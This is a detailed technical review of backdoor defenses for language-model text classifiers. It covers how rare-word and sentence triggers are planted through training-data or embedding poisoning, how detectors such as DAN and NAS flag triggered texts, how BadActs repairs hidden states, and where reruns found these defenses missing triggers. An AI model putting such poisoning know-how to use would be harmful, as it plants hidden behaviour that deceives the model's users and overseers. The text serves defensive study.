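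This substitute would be less reliable for a two-label text classifier. In the first layer of the two-feature example, triggered negative reviews average (−2, 4) and all clean reviews average (0, 0). Subtracting the difference moves the average triggered review to (0, 0), which is on the boundary between the labels. This difference includes both the trigger's effect and the ordinary difference between negative reviews and reviews in general. The error should be smaller with ten classes, because triggered images come from nine of them and so resemble the clean mixture more closely.

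False alarms would distort the average further. If 1% of incoming texts contain the trigger and the detector flags all of them plus 20% of clean texts, the false alarm rate BadActs allows, only about 5% of the flagged texts contain the trigger, so the average would mostly reflect unusual clean texts.

A defender can also find the harmful direction without measuring the trigger's shift. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues do this for images in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025). They draw a vector from each class's centroid to the target class's centroid, then fine-tune the model on clean images with a penalty that discourages movement along these vectors. The defender needs to know or infer the target class, but a variant avoids this by treating each class as the target in turn.

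The vectors are useful only in layers where the trigger pushes inputs toward the target class. In the two-feature example, the vector from negative to positive is (4, 0). The trigger's shift in the first layer, (0, 4), is perpendicular to this vector, while its shift in the later layer, (3.5, 4), has a cosine similarity of 0.66 with it. Amula and colleagues found good alignment in the last convolutional layer of their image model and applied the penalty there.

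For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the defense reduced attack success from 88.9% to 0.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.7%. Because the defense changes the weights, it doesn't need to identify the original class of each suspicious input. Amula and colleagues judge it by attack success and clean accuracy, not by how many triggered images got their true label back.

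## How well did it work against rare-word and sentence triggers?

In their developers' own tests on BERT, DAN and BadActs worked well against the two main triggers. DAN detected more than 99% of texts containing a rare word or a trigger sentence. BadActs lowered attack success from nearly 100% to an average of 9.9% for rare words and 15.5% for sentences. It did noticeably worse on SST-2 than on the other datasets, and DAN's results depended on how the attacker planted the trigger.

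These results date from 2022 and 2024, and Hu and colleagues have since retested both methods. The two original sets of results aren't fully independent, because Sishuo Chen, first author of the DAN paper, also worked on BadActs with Yi and colleagues.

### How DAN was tested

Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data, half the share used in the BadActs tests, and fine-tuned BERT-base on it for three passes. The rare-word trigger was "mb", "bb" or "mn". The trigger sentence differed by dataset and was longer than the five-word sentence used for BadActs.

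| Dataset | Clean set | Average length | Trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,000 texts | 19 words | "I have watched it with my friends three weeks ago." |
| IMDB | 2,000 texts | 230 words | "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend." |
| Twitter | 8,000 texts | 17 words | "Here are my thoughts and my comments for this thing." |

The Twitter collection contains tweets labeled offensive or non-offensive, and the attacker's target label is "non-offensive". With no defense, both attacks succeeded 100% of the time, except for the rare-word attack on IMDB, which succeeded 96.35% of the time.

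### What DAN detected

The table shows DAN's false acceptance rate in percent, at a threshold that flags 5% of clean validation texts. It covers the same six attacks as the earlier layer-by-layer comparison.

| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Sentence | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| RIPPLES | 2.80 | 11.22 | 2.13 |
| Layerwise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
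| Embedding | 0.00 | 2.27 | 30.09 |
| Data-free embedding | 0.00 | 5.21 | 21.39 |
| Average | 0.51 | 3.12 | 9.47 |

DAN missed almost none of the plain rare-word and sentence attacks (the first two rows). The length of the text made little difference. The rare word is one of about 231 words in an average IMDB review, yet DAN missed only three in 10,000 of the reviews containing it.

On test texts, the false rejection rate for these two attacks was 5.3% to 7.7%, somewhat above the intended 5%. It was highest for rare words on Twitter. Because DAN flagged more texts there than intended, its 0.64% miss rate is slightly lower than it would be at a 5% false rejection rate.

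#### The same words, planted differently

Five of the six attacks use rare words, and the first row alone makes rare-word detection look better than it was. On Twitter, DAN missed 0.64% of triggered texts when the attacker poisoned the training data in the usual way, but 30.09% when the attacker changed only the trigger word's starting vector. Both attacks draw their trigger from the same three strings, so what the model learned to do with the word evidently matters more than which word it is.

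One possible explanation is that embedding poisoning leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the trigger passes through layers that never learned a special response to it. The hidden states might therefore resemble those of ordinary non-offensive tweets more closely. But DAN caught every text under the same attack on SST-2, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The average miss rate was highest on Twitter, which had the largest clean set of the three datasets, and lowest on SST-2, which had the smallest. If the noisy covariance matrix were DAN's main problem in these tests, the pattern would be reversed, so a shortage of clean texts doesn't explain the misses.

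#### When the user fine-tunes the model first

Chen and colleagues also tested the case where a user downloads a poisoned model and fine-tunes it on clean SST-2 data. The attacker had planted the backdoor with IMDB or Yelp reviews. The sentence trigger still worked every time after this fine-tuning, and DAN caught every text that contained it. The researchers left out the plain rare-word attack because it no longer had a high success rate after fine-tuning.

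Against the four stronger rare-word attacks, DAN missed at most 0.05% of triggered texts, compared with 2.80% against RIPPLES when the user deployed the poisoned SST-2 model directly. This may be because the user's fine-tuning data contains no triggered texts labeled "positive", so this last stage of training doesn't move those texts closer to the genuine positive reviews.

Some attackers poison a general pretrained model without knowing what task it will be used for. After the user fine-tunes the model, the attacker tries the planted triggers to find one that produces the desired label. Chen and colleagues tested two such attacks, NeuBA and BadPre. On both SST-2 and IMDB, DAN detected all texts with NeuBA's triggers, which are rare symbols such as "∈". It missed 0.45% of SST-2 texts with BadPre's trigger "mn".

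#### Two other models

DAN detected sentence triggers almost perfectly in BERT, but less well in other models of about the same size. In RoBERTa, it missed 0.33% of texts with rare words and 4.18% of those with the sentence. In DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT with 184 million weights, it missed 0.22% of texts with rare words and 44.92% of those with the sentence.

#### Earlier detectors

These miss rates were a large improvement on earlier methods, especially for sentences. Chen and colleagues compared DAN with two detectors that alter the input and watch how the prediction changes:

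- STRIP makes 20 copies of a text, replaces some of the words in each, and flags the text if the predictions hardly vary.
- RAP adds a word chosen to lower the model's confidence on clean texts, and flags a text if the confidence stays high.

On SST-2, STRIP missed 98% of texts with rare-word triggers and 92% of those with the sentence trigger. RAP missed only 0.61% of texts with rare-word triggers, but 43.60% of those with the sentence trigger. DAN needs one pass through the model, compared with two for RAP and 20 for STRIP.

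In a comparison that also included a word-deletion method, DAN had the lowest miss rate, or tied for it, in 13 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset. On Twitter, however, RAP had a lower miss rate than DAN against rare words (0.07%) and a much lower one against data-free embedding poisoning (8.20%, compared with DAN's 21.39%).

### How many labels BadActs restored

After BadActs detects a trigger, it still has to repair the hidden states. The table gives Yi and colleagues' results, in percent, for BERT-base with 20% of the training data poisoned. Attack success was at least 99.9% in every case before the defense.

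| Dataset | Rare word: attack success | Rare word: poisoned accuracy | Sentence: attack success | Sentence: poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.86 | 81.14 | 31.25 | 68.75 |
| YELP | 6.60 | 93.40 | 19.25 | 80.75 |
| HSOL | 6.19 | 93.81 | 9.98 | 90.02 |
| AG's News | 7.89 | 86.51 | 1.53 | about 90.5 |
| Average | 9.9 | 88.7 | 15.5 | 82.5 |

BadActs clearly weakens both attacks but doesn't stop them. SST-2 has about 900 negative test sentences. After the repair, the model still labeled about 170 of them positive when they contained a rare word, and about 285 when they contained the trigger sentence. An attacker who can send several messages would soon get one through.

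On the three two-label datasets, the sentence trigger was harder to repair than the rare-word trigger. A plausible reason is that a rare word such as "cf" or "mn" can act through neurons that ordinary text rarely activates, while a sentence of common words is more likely to involve neurons with wide intervals. Yi and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

The order reverses on AG's News, where the sentence trigger has an attack success of only 1.53%. The model assigned about 8% of the news items containing that trigger a topic that was neither the true one nor the attacker's target. Some of these errors are unrelated to the backdoor, since the same model mislabels nearly 6% of clean news items.

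### Comparison with a model that was never attacked

Realistically, repair can at best raise a model's poisoned accuracy to that of models with no backdoor. In Yi and colleagues' tests, models with no backdoor averaged 93.9% with rare-word triggers and 90.7% with the sentence trigger.

The next table sets BadActs' poisoned accuracy against this ceiling. SST-2 is separate because it differs so much from the other three datasets.

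| Trigger and dataset | After repair | Model never attacked | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, SST-2 | 81.1 | 90.2 | 90% |
| Rare word, other three | 91.2 | 95.1 | 96% |
| Sentence, SST-2 | 68.8 | 81.6 | 84% |
| Sentence, other three | 87.1 | 93.7 | 93% |

By this measure the repair looks considerably better, particularly against the sentence trigger. Average poisoned accuracy is 6.2 points lower for the sentence than for rare words, but models that were never attacked also show 3.2 points of that gap. About half of the sentence trigger's apparent extra resistance to repair therefore comes from adding five irrelevant words to a short text. On SST-2, the share is about 70%.

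SST-2 remains the hardest dataset after this correction. It has the lowest clean accuracy of the four, which suggests that more of its sentences express only a mild opinion. As the two-feature example showed, mild reviews need a more complete repair than harsh ones. SST-2 also has the smallest clean set, so the learned intervals may be less accurate. Its short texts can't be the whole reason, because HSOL's texts are even shorter, averaging 14 words, and BadActs repaired them well.

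### Missed triggers and failed repairs

Attack success after the defense includes both the texts that NAS missed and those it flagged but clamping failed to repair. Since the backdoor still works on nearly every missed text, the attack success rate is an upper limit on the share that NAS missed. For sentence triggers on AG's News, that limit is 1.53%.

Rare words on AG's News are the clearest case of missed triggers. When Yi and colleagues removed the detector, NAS, and clamped every input, poisoned accuracy rose from 86.51% to 90.18%. This change could only help with texts that NAS had let through, so NAS must have missed at least 3.7% of the triggered items. It can't have missed more than about 7.9%, the attack success rate with the detector in place. Missed triggers therefore caused at least roughly half of the attacks that still succeeded.

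When every input is clamped, the rare-word and sentence triggers give almost the same result on AG's News (about 90.5%). The rare word's higher attack success on this dataset therefore seems to come largely from the detector rather than from the trigger being harder to repair.

This case may be difficult for NAS because clean news items cover four topics. Neurons that respond to topic vary widely across those items, so their three-sigma intervals are wide and a single odd word may push few neurons outside them. The five-word sentence presumably disturbs more neurons, since NAS caught nearly all the items containing it.

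Clamping everything would avoid missed triggers altogether, but at a price in clean accuracy.

On SST-2, failed repairs appear to be the main problem. When Hu and colleagues later tested NAS on BERT, it missed 0.32% of SST-2 texts with rare words and none with the sentence, even though their threshold allowed far fewer false alarms than the 20% allowed in the BadActs tests. If detection was similarly good in the original experiments, nearly all of the 18.86% and 31.25% of attacks that survived were on texts that BadActs had flagged and clamped. Better detection would then hardly lower those figures, and the defense would need tighter intervals or a different way of moving the hidden states.

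### Style and syntax triggers

BadActs was much less successful against triggers that rewrite the whole text. Yi and colleagues report an average attack success of 23.90% and an average poisoned accuracy of 73.71% across all four triggers and four datasets. Without the rare-word and sentence results, the averages for style and syntax triggers are about 35% and 62%. The worst documented case is the syntax trigger on SST-2, the row that misprints 51.21% for both measures. The overall averages fit a poisoned accuracy of 51.21% and an attack success of 48.79%, so the attack success figure is probably the misprint. Clamping every input in this case still left an attack success of 42.76%, so the detector caused only a small part of the failure.

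## What does the repair cost on clean inputs?

Repair can also change the labels of texts that contain no trigger. In Yi and colleagues' tests on BERT, BadActs lowered clean accuracy by an average of about 0.4 percentage points when it clamped only the texts that NAS flagged, and by about 2.8 points when it clamped every text. However, Hu and colleagues measured much larger losses in a rerun.

### Choosing the baseline

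BadActs lowers average clean accuracy by 0.37 points, from 93.47% to 93.10%, when the same backdoored models are compared with and without it. Yi and colleagues' main results instead compare BadActs with models that have no backdoor, which average 94.28%. That gap is 1.18 points, but about two-thirds of it comes from the attack.

The table gives clean accuracy, in percent, for models with the two main backdoors.

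| Dataset | Backdoor | No defense | Clamping flagged texts | Clamping every text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare word | 90.23 | 89.84 | 86.16 |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 90.66 | 89.51 | 83.31 |
| YELP | Rare word | 95.10 | 94.60 | 91.50 |
| YELP | Sentence | 95.10 | 94.60 | 91.40 |
| HSOL | Rare word | 95.25 | 95.17 | 94.73 |
| HSOL | Sentence | 94.81 | 94.81 | 95.17 |
| AG's News | Rare word | 94.42 | 93.47 | 91.93 |
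| AG's News | Sentence | 94.26 | 93.92 | 92.99 |

Clean accuracy falls most on SST-2 with the sentence backdoor. Clamping every text lowers accuracy by 7.35 points, or about 130 of the roughly 1,800 test reviews. With the detector, the loss is 1.15 points, or about 20 reviews. On HSOL, accuracy barely changes, and in one case it rises by about seven texts in 2,000, probably by chance.

### What the detector saves

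Because unflagged texts keep their labels, the detector should reduce the loss in proportion, provided that clamping would harm flagged and unflagged texts equally often:

expected loss = share of clean texts flagged × loss from clamping every text

For the sentence backdoor on SST-2, with a fifth of clean texts flagged, the formula predicts a loss of 0.2 × 7.35 = 1.47 points, compared with the 1.15 that Yi and colleagues observed. Over all four datasets and four kinds of trigger, it predicts 0.55 points, and the actual loss was 0.37. It can also underestimate the loss, as it does for rare words on AG's News, where it predicts 0.50 points and the actual loss was 0.95.

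The detector reduced the loss of clean accuracy, usually without weakening protection. In six of the eight cases in the table, poisoned accuracy was identical to two decimal places with and without the detector. The exceptions were rare-word triggers on AG's News, where NAS missed some triggered items, and the sentence trigger on HSOL, where poisoned accuracy differed by 0.4 points.

#### Setting the false alarm rate

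Yi and colleagues also varied the share of clean validation texts that NAS may flag. These are their averages over all four triggers and all four datasets, in percent:

| Clean texts flagged | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.33 | 70.50 | 27.19 |
| 20 | 93.10 | 73.71 | 23.90 |
| 30 | 92.86 | 74.50 | 23.09 |
| 40 | 92.63 | 74.94 | 22.65 |
| All (no detector) | 90.71 | 75.28 | 22.31 |

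Going from the 10% setting to 20% lowers clean accuracy by 0.23 points and raises poisoned accuracy by 3.2 points. The next step lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount but raises poisoned accuracy by only 0.8 points. Removing the detector is not worthwhile, since it lowers clean accuracy by another 1.9 points compared with the 40% setting and raises poisoned accuracy by 0.3 points.

Whether a setting is worth using depends on how much of the incoming text contains a trigger. Without a defense, the classifier labels fewer than 3% of triggered texts correctly. At the 20% setting, BadActs therefore produces more correct labels overall than no defense once triggered texts make up about 0.5% of the input.

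The choice between 10% and 20% is closer. If all errors count equally, 20% is better only when at least about 7% of texts contain a trigger. If 1% do, 20% is better when mislabeling a triggered text does at least seven times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That seems plausible for a spam or hate-speech filter, where the attacker chooses which messages get through.

The trade-off figures also show that clamping does more harm, on average, to the clean texts whose activations are most normal by NAS's measure than to those whose activations are most unusual. Up to 40%, clamping each additional tenth of the clean texts loses at most 0.24 points. Clamping the remaining 60%, which are the most normal, loses 0.32 points per tenth. A likely reason is that the learned intervals can be much narrower than the ones NAS uses, so a text can be normal by NAS's measure and still lose values that mattered.

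### Why clamping changes clean labels

The training loss for the intervals accepts some damage to clean scores in exchange for tighter bounds, and it accepts more damage when fewer texts suffer it. In the earlier single-neuron example, let the share of clean texts with the high value of 2 be q instead of 20%. As long as the best upper bound lies between 1 and 2, it is

u = 2 − λ/(2qw²)

where w is the neuron's effect on a class score and λ is the weight on narrow intervals. With λ = 0.2 and w = 1, the bound cuts off 0.5 when 20% of clean texts have the high value. When only 10% have it, the bound cuts off 1, which removes everything that distinguished those texts on this neuron.

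If the neuron supports the label "positive", a review with the high value loses 0.5 or 1 from its positive score. A strongly positive review keeps its label, but one that the model favored as positive by only 0.3 becomes negative. The repair is therefore most likely to harm predictions that rely on rare but legitimate activations, especially for texts that were already close to the decision boundary. This would fit the large losses on SST-2, which has many mildly worded reviews.

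*Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) argues that, in classifiers generally, clamping preserves a class's score for inputs that follow the class's usual distribution but may lower it for other inputs. The paper uses this to explain why clamping weakens a trigger. Clamping can lower the score of an unusual clean text in the same way.

The clean set adds a second source of error, because the bounds can protect only the activation patterns that appear in it. A pattern that occurs in one text per 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a clean set of 1,000 texts. In a set of 12,000, it would typically appear about 12 times.

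### Does a larger clean set help?

Yi and colleagues don't report a test that varies the size of the clean set, and no other published experiment on repairing text classifiers appears to do so. Hu and colleagues found that 200 clean texts can be enough for DUP's detector, but this doesn't show that 200 are enough to learn 18,432 bounds.

Yi and colleagues' results contain a hint that small clean sets lead to overfitting. Their example of the accuracy requirement is a drop of less than 3% on the clean set, but when BadActs clamped every SST-2 test text, accuracy dropped by 4.1 to 7.4 points across the four backdoors. If the 3% limit applied in these runs, the bounds fitted the clean set considerably better than new texts from the same source. The SST-2 clean set has about 1,000 texts, so BadActs had to learn about 18 bounds per text.

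Comparing datasets doesn't clearly show whether a larger clean set reduces the loss. The average loss from clamping every text falls from 5.9 points on SST-2 to 3.8 on YELP (3,000 clean texts) and 1.5 on AG's News (12,000). But HSOL has only 2,000 clean texts and shows no loss, possibly because abusive words determine most of its labels by a wide margin. Running BadActs on one dataset with several sizes of clean set would separate the effect of size from differences between datasets.

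The detection threshold seems less sensitive than the bounds, at least when the clean set and the test texts come from the same source. Hu and colleagues set NAS to flag 5% of clean texts, and it flagged between 4.0% and 6.3% of clean test texts across 48 combinations of dataset, trigger and model.

DAN's threshold failed completely in some of Hu and colleagues' AG's News tests. If NAS's threshold failed in the same way, BadActs would clamp the hidden states of every text, and the loss on clean AG's News texts would rise from about 0.4 points to 1.5.

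### When real texts differ from the clean set

A defender's clean set might consist of film reviews while the deployed classifier also receives reviews of restaurants or phones. None of the BadActs experiments covers such a shift, which could reduce accuracy on clean texts in two ways. More clean texts would have unusual activations, so NAS would flag more of them. Clamping would also do more damage to each flagged text, because the bounds would reflect what matters in film reviews. Yi and colleagues measured the losses from clamping every text, but only on test texts from the same source as the clean set, so those losses are not an upper limit for a classifier that receives other kinds of reviews.

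The closest evidence comes from generative language models and involves a different signal. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects triggers using an acceptance rate, which reflects how closely two models' next-word predictions match. On clean inputs, this rate is lower and more variable for open-ended summarization than for structured tasks, so a threshold set on one kind of prompt can be badly wrong for another. The rate still helped detect triggers in all four domains tested, with an AUROC of 87.4% on XSum, a difficult summarization dataset.

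*SpecGuard* proposes setting the threshold on representative traffic from the deployment. For BadActs, this would correct the false alarm rate, but the defender would also have to relearn the bounds. Both steps need texts known to be free of triggers, and the defender can't assume live traffic is free of them.

### Models without a backdoor

A defender usually doesn't know whether a downloaded model has a backdoor. If it has none, any clean accuracy lost to the repair is lost for no benefit. Yi and colleagues report no results for BadActs on an unpoisoned text classifier, so the available figures come from image models.

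*Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) clamps activations with upper bounds learned from a small clean set. The method limits how far one class's score can exceed the others, whereas BadActs penalizes wide intervals. The table shows the paper's accuracy figures for unpoisoned models, in percent. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain photographs of many kinds of objects, and GTSRB contains traffic signs.

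| Dataset | No defense | Clamping every image | Relabeling flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.41 | 87.47 | 88.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.49 | 66.38 | 66.31 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.92 | 57.42 | 56.89 |
| GTSRB | 94.86 | 90.08 | 90.39 |

Clamping every image lowered the accuracy of the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 models by 3.9 points, slightly more than the 1.7 to 3.3 points that models with six kinds of backdoor lost. The loss evidently comes from clamping itself. *MM-BD* (2022), an earlier image defense whose training objective is much closer to that of BadActs, is designed to avoid significant losses on clean images. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it lowered the accuracy of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 models by 2.7 points.

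The detector helps much less here than in BadActs, partly because every false alarm on a correctly classified image causes an error. The detector flags an image when clamping reduces the leading class's margin by an unusual amount, and the defense then excludes the original label and picks the clamped network's best alternative. In BadActs, the clamped network can still return the original label after a false alarm.

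Wang and colleagues aimed to flag 0.5% of clean images, but their detector flagged far more. Only flagged images can change labels, so a 2.4-point loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 means that the detector flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, about five times the target. On GTSRB it must have flagged at least 4.5%, nearly nine times the target. Wang and colleagues warn that the rate can miss its target because a small clean set gives only a rough estimate of the normal range.

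Projection can damage harmless models too. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) applied it to a harmless language-model adapter (a small set of added weights) trained to give concise answers. The average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, so they recommend screening adapters for suspicious behavior before projecting.

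## Do the results hold for other teams, larger models and attackers who adapt?

BadActs' detector, NAS, did as well in an outside rerun on BERT as in its developers' own tests, but the repair step did worse. DAN, another detector, did far worse in two reruns than in its original tests. On other models, both detectors often miss most triggered texts at a threshold that flags 5% of clean ones, and the published tests of the repair cover only BERT. Attackers who trained their backdoors to produce more normal hidden states usually weakened the defenses only moderately, but the defenses' own developers ran all of these tests.

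### Reruns on SST-2

Three teams have repeated parts of this work to compare it with their own defenses. Yi and colleagues reran DAN to compare it with NAS. Hu and colleagues reran DAN, NAS and the whole of BadActs. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) reran BadActs in *BadLLM-TG*, which proposes a defense that uses a large language model to reconstruct the trigger. All three teams poisoned 20% of the training data.

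The table gives the results for BERT on SST-2, in percent.

| Method and measure | Tested by | Rare word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, false acceptance rate | Chen and colleagues (original) | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| DAN, false acceptance rate | Hu and colleagues | 40.68 | 95.61 |
| DAN, AUROC | Yi and colleagues | 70.42 | 64.63 |
| DAN, AUROC | Hu and colleagues | 90.97 | 57.96 |
| NAS, AUROC | Yi and colleagues (original) | 98.77 | 97.96 |
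| NAS, AUROC | Hu and colleagues | 99.14 | 99.45 |
| BadActs, attack success | Yi and colleagues (original) | 18.86 | 31.25 |
| BadActs, attack success | Hu and colleagues | 37.83 | 53.86 |
| BadActs, attack success | Zhang and colleagues | 18.38 | 50.55 |
| BadActs, clean accuracy | Yi and colleagues (original) | 89.84 | 89.51 |
| BadActs, clean accuracy | Hu and colleagues | 82.40 | 71.35 |
| BadActs, clean accuracy | Zhang and colleagues | 89.40 | 89.60 |

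NAS also gave similar results on the other datasets. For rare-word and sentence triggers on SST-2, YELP and AG's News, Hu and colleagues' AUROCs for NAS differ from Yi and colleagues' by an average of 1.2 points. For DAN, the average difference is 10 points. With rare words, Hu and colleagues' figure for DAN is 21 points higher on SST-2 and 11 points lower on AG's News. NAS was less stable against syntax triggers on SST-2, where its AUROC fell from 88.83% to 72.77%.

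### Why DAN did worse

Misuse of the method is an unlikely explanation for the poor results in Yi and colleagues' tests, because DAN's first author was on the team. The published results rule out some other causes:

- The later teams used more poisoned data than Chen and colleagues, more training passes and a shorter trigger sentence. These changes didn't hide the triggers, since DUP's distance separated triggered from clean texts almost perfectly under the same conditions.
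- Chen and colleagues count errors only among texts that the model gives the protected label, which might have made DAN look better. But their layer-by-layer AUROCs, which include clean texts with either label, are also nearly perfect at the best layers.
- The later teams may have used the weaker version of DAN in the code's example command. But that version missed only 4.89% of sentence triggers in Chen and colleagues' tests, so it can't account for a miss rate of 95.61%.

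The choice of texts may still explain why another detector, RAP, also did worse. It missed 0.61% of texts with rare words in Chen and colleagues' tests, but its AUROC was only 64.22% in Yi and colleagues' tests. RAP adds its own word to a text and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in the protected label doesn't fall enough. The classifier already has little confidence that a clean negative review is "positive", so RAP could wrongly flag the review if the test included clean texts with both labels.

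The noisy covariance matrix is still the most likely cause of DAN's low scores. The choice of layers can't explain them, because DUP's detector reached an AUROC of 99.56% for rare-word triggers and 99.80% for the sentence trigger when Hu and colleagues ran it on all 12 layers of BERT. Averaging over layers made DAN worse, so the main remaining differences are DUP's shrinkage and its single centroid.

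A noisy matrix could also explain why results vary so much between teams. For normally distributed data, estimating the matrix from 1,000 texts instead of 800 would lower the average squared distance of new clean texts from about 21,000 to about 3,400. Small differences in how each team split its data or computed the inverse could therefore change the scores a lot. None of the teams tested this directly.

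### Why the repair did worse

Hu and colleagues used the same model, share of poisoned data, number of training passes and trigger sentence as Yi and colleagues, so training conditions can't easily explain why the two sets of BadActs results differ. Missed triggers can't explain it either, because NAS missed at most 0.32% of the texts containing the trigger in Hu and colleagues' detection tests. Nearly all the successful attacks must therefore have worked despite clamping.

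The loss of clean accuracy is harder to explain. Without a defense, Hu and colleagues' two models classified 90.72% and 90.28% of clean texts correctly. BadActs lowered those accuracies by 8.3 points with the rare-word backdoor and 18.9 points with the sentence backdoor. They say they set BadActs to flag 5% of clean texts, and in their detection tests NAS flagged 5.5% and 6.0%. BadActs changes only the texts it flags, so at those rates it could have lowered accuracy by at most 5.5 and 6.0 points.

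BadActs must therefore have clamped far more clean texts than the settings imply, including at least 18.9% of them for the sentence backdoor. The detector may have been switched off, but that would explain only part of the loss, because clamping every text caused a loss of only 4.1 and 7.4 points in Yi and colleagues' tests. The learned intervals probably also did more damage than in those tests. Yi and colleagues' paper gives no value for the weight on narrow intervals, so a team repeating the work must use the published code or choose a value itself.

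This damage also makes the attack success rate harder to interpret. With the sentence backdoor, the defended model mislabeled 28.65% of clean reviews. If the errors fell equally on positive and negative reviews, about 29% of negative reviews would have been labeled positive even without a trigger. If they all fell on negative reviews, the share would be about 57%, which is higher than the attack success rate of 53.86%. Some of the apparent attack successes may therefore be ordinary errors. Accuracy for each label would show how many, but Hu and colleagues don't report it.

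The two teams' results differ most in clean accuracy. The table gives each team's averages on SST-2 over all four kinds of trigger, with the misprinted syntax result corrected.

| Tested by | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 39.1 | 89.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | 44.8 | 77.3 |

Attack success is only about six points higher in the rerun because BadActs did better there against style and syntax triggers (45.55% and 42.08%) than in the original tests. But it protected less against the two main triggers and did much more harm to clean texts.

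### The second rerun of BadActs

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, BadActs lowered clean accuracy by only about two points, from 91.86% to 89.89%, averaged over three datasets and four kinds of trigger. Hu and colleagues' losses therefore more likely came from their particular settings or code than from clamping in general.

Attack success was a different matter. The table compares the rates after repair, in percent.

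| Dataset | Rare word: Yi and colleagues | Rare word: Zhang and colleagues | Sentence: Yi and colleagues | Sentence: Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.86 | 18.38 | 31.25 | 50.55 |
| HSOL | 6.19 | 0.30 | 9.98 | 16.94 |
| AG's News | 7.89 | 92.83 | 1.53 | 72.95 |

The rare-word result on SST-2 replicated almost exactly. For the sentence trigger, both outside teams found that slightly more than half of the attacks still succeeded, so the original figure of 31.25% looks too low. Across all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger, average attack success was 51% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and about 25% in Yi and colleagues'.

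In Zhang and colleagues' test, the repair failed almost completely on AG's News, where it had originally worked best against the sentence trigger. The attack still succeeded 92.83% of the time. Missed triggers may explain part of this, but NAS would have had to miss nearly all of them to explain the whole failure. When Hu and colleagues tested NAS on BERT with a threshold that flags 5% of clean texts, it missed 29.65% of news items with rare words and 17.33% of those with the sentence. With Yi and colleagues' 20% threshold, it missed at most about 8% and 1.5%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues don't say which threshold they used.

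Zhang and colleagues' figures also warrant caution. Their rare-word attack on AG's News succeeded 83.55% of the time with no defense and nine percentage points more often with BadActs. Clamping could push a few extra texts toward the target label, but an increase this large suggests that the two figures come from different models or that one is wrong. Six of the clean accuracies on HSOL, across three defenses, are exactly 89.54%, which is also suspicious.

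Zhang et al. and Hu et al. were promoting rival methods and had little incentive to find the best settings for BadActs. Yi et al. were in the same position when they tested DAN. Still, the evidence for NAS on BERT is now fairly strong, because a team with a competing detector confirmed it. The repair has comparable support only for rare words on SST-2 and HSOL, and the HSOL figures are in doubt.

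### Detection on other models

Hu and colleagues also tested the detectors on BART, LLaMA 3B and Qwen 3B, another language model with about three billion weights. The table gives their SST-2 results in percent. "Missed" is the false acceptance rate at a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean texts.

| Model and trigger | DAN: AUROC | DAN: missed | NAS: AUROC | NAS: missed | DUP: AUROC | DUP: missed |
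|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, rare word | 83.64 | 71.93 | 94.64 | 80.92 | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| BART, sentence | 74.38 | 93.09 | 85.86 | 89.91 | 98.96 | 2.96 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 62.21 | 88.82 | 87.62 | 82.57 | 94.39 | 32.13 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 59.31 | 89.69 | 93.30 | 86.84 | 97.93 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, rare word | 64.66 | 87.61 | 94.21 | 83.22 | 98.29 | 0.44 |
| Qwen, sentence | 55.42 | 98.03 | 96.75 | 7.02 | 99.18 | 0.00 |

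NAS, which had caught almost every triggered text on BERT, missed more than 80% of them in five of these six cases. Model size alone can't explain this, because BART is about as large as BERT and NAS did as badly on BART as on LLaMA.

#### How a high AUROC can hide a high miss rate

With rare words on BART, NAS had an AUROC of 94.64% but missed 80.92% of the triggered texts. It flagged 4.61% of clean texts, so it caught a triggered text only if that text looked more suspicious than about 95% of clean texts. Even if the 19% it caught looked more suspicious than every clean text, an AUROC of 94.64% means that the missed texts looked more suspicious than about 93% of clean texts on average. Most of the missed texts therefore probably fell just short of the threshold.

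The AUROC does set an upper limit on the miss rate. Every triggered text that NAS misses looks less suspicious than all the clean texts it flags, and each of those comparisons lowers the AUROC. Therefore

share of triggered texts missed ≤ (1 − AUROC) / share of clean texts flagged

For rare words on BART, the limit on the share of missed texts is 5.36/4.61, or 116%, so the AUROC doesn't guarantee that NAS catches any poisoned texts at this threshold. If NAS flagged 20% of clean texts, as it does in BadActs, the limit would be 5.36/20, or 27%, and NAS would catch at least 73% of the poisoned texts instead of 19%. For the sentence trigger on BART, the AUROC is lower and the limit at 20% is 71%, so loosening the threshold might not help much.

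#### Differences between datasets

The results also depend heavily on the dataset. Averaged over the three models and the two main triggers, NAS missed 72% of triggered texts on SST-2, 19% on YELP and 72% on AG's News. DAN missed 88%, 73% and 31%, respectively.

DAN was therefore the better detector on AG's News at this threshold, although a defender choosing by AUROC would sometimes have picked NAS. With rare words on LLaMA, for example, NAS had an AUROC of 92% and DAN 87%, but NAS missed 77% of the triggered items and DAN missed 33%.

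DAN's improvement on AG's News fits the covariance explanation, since the clean set there is much larger. The problem should be especially severe for LLaMA 3B, whose hidden states have 3,072 numbers. With BERT, however, DAN did worse on AG's News, missing an average of 77% of triggered texts compared with 68% on SST-2.

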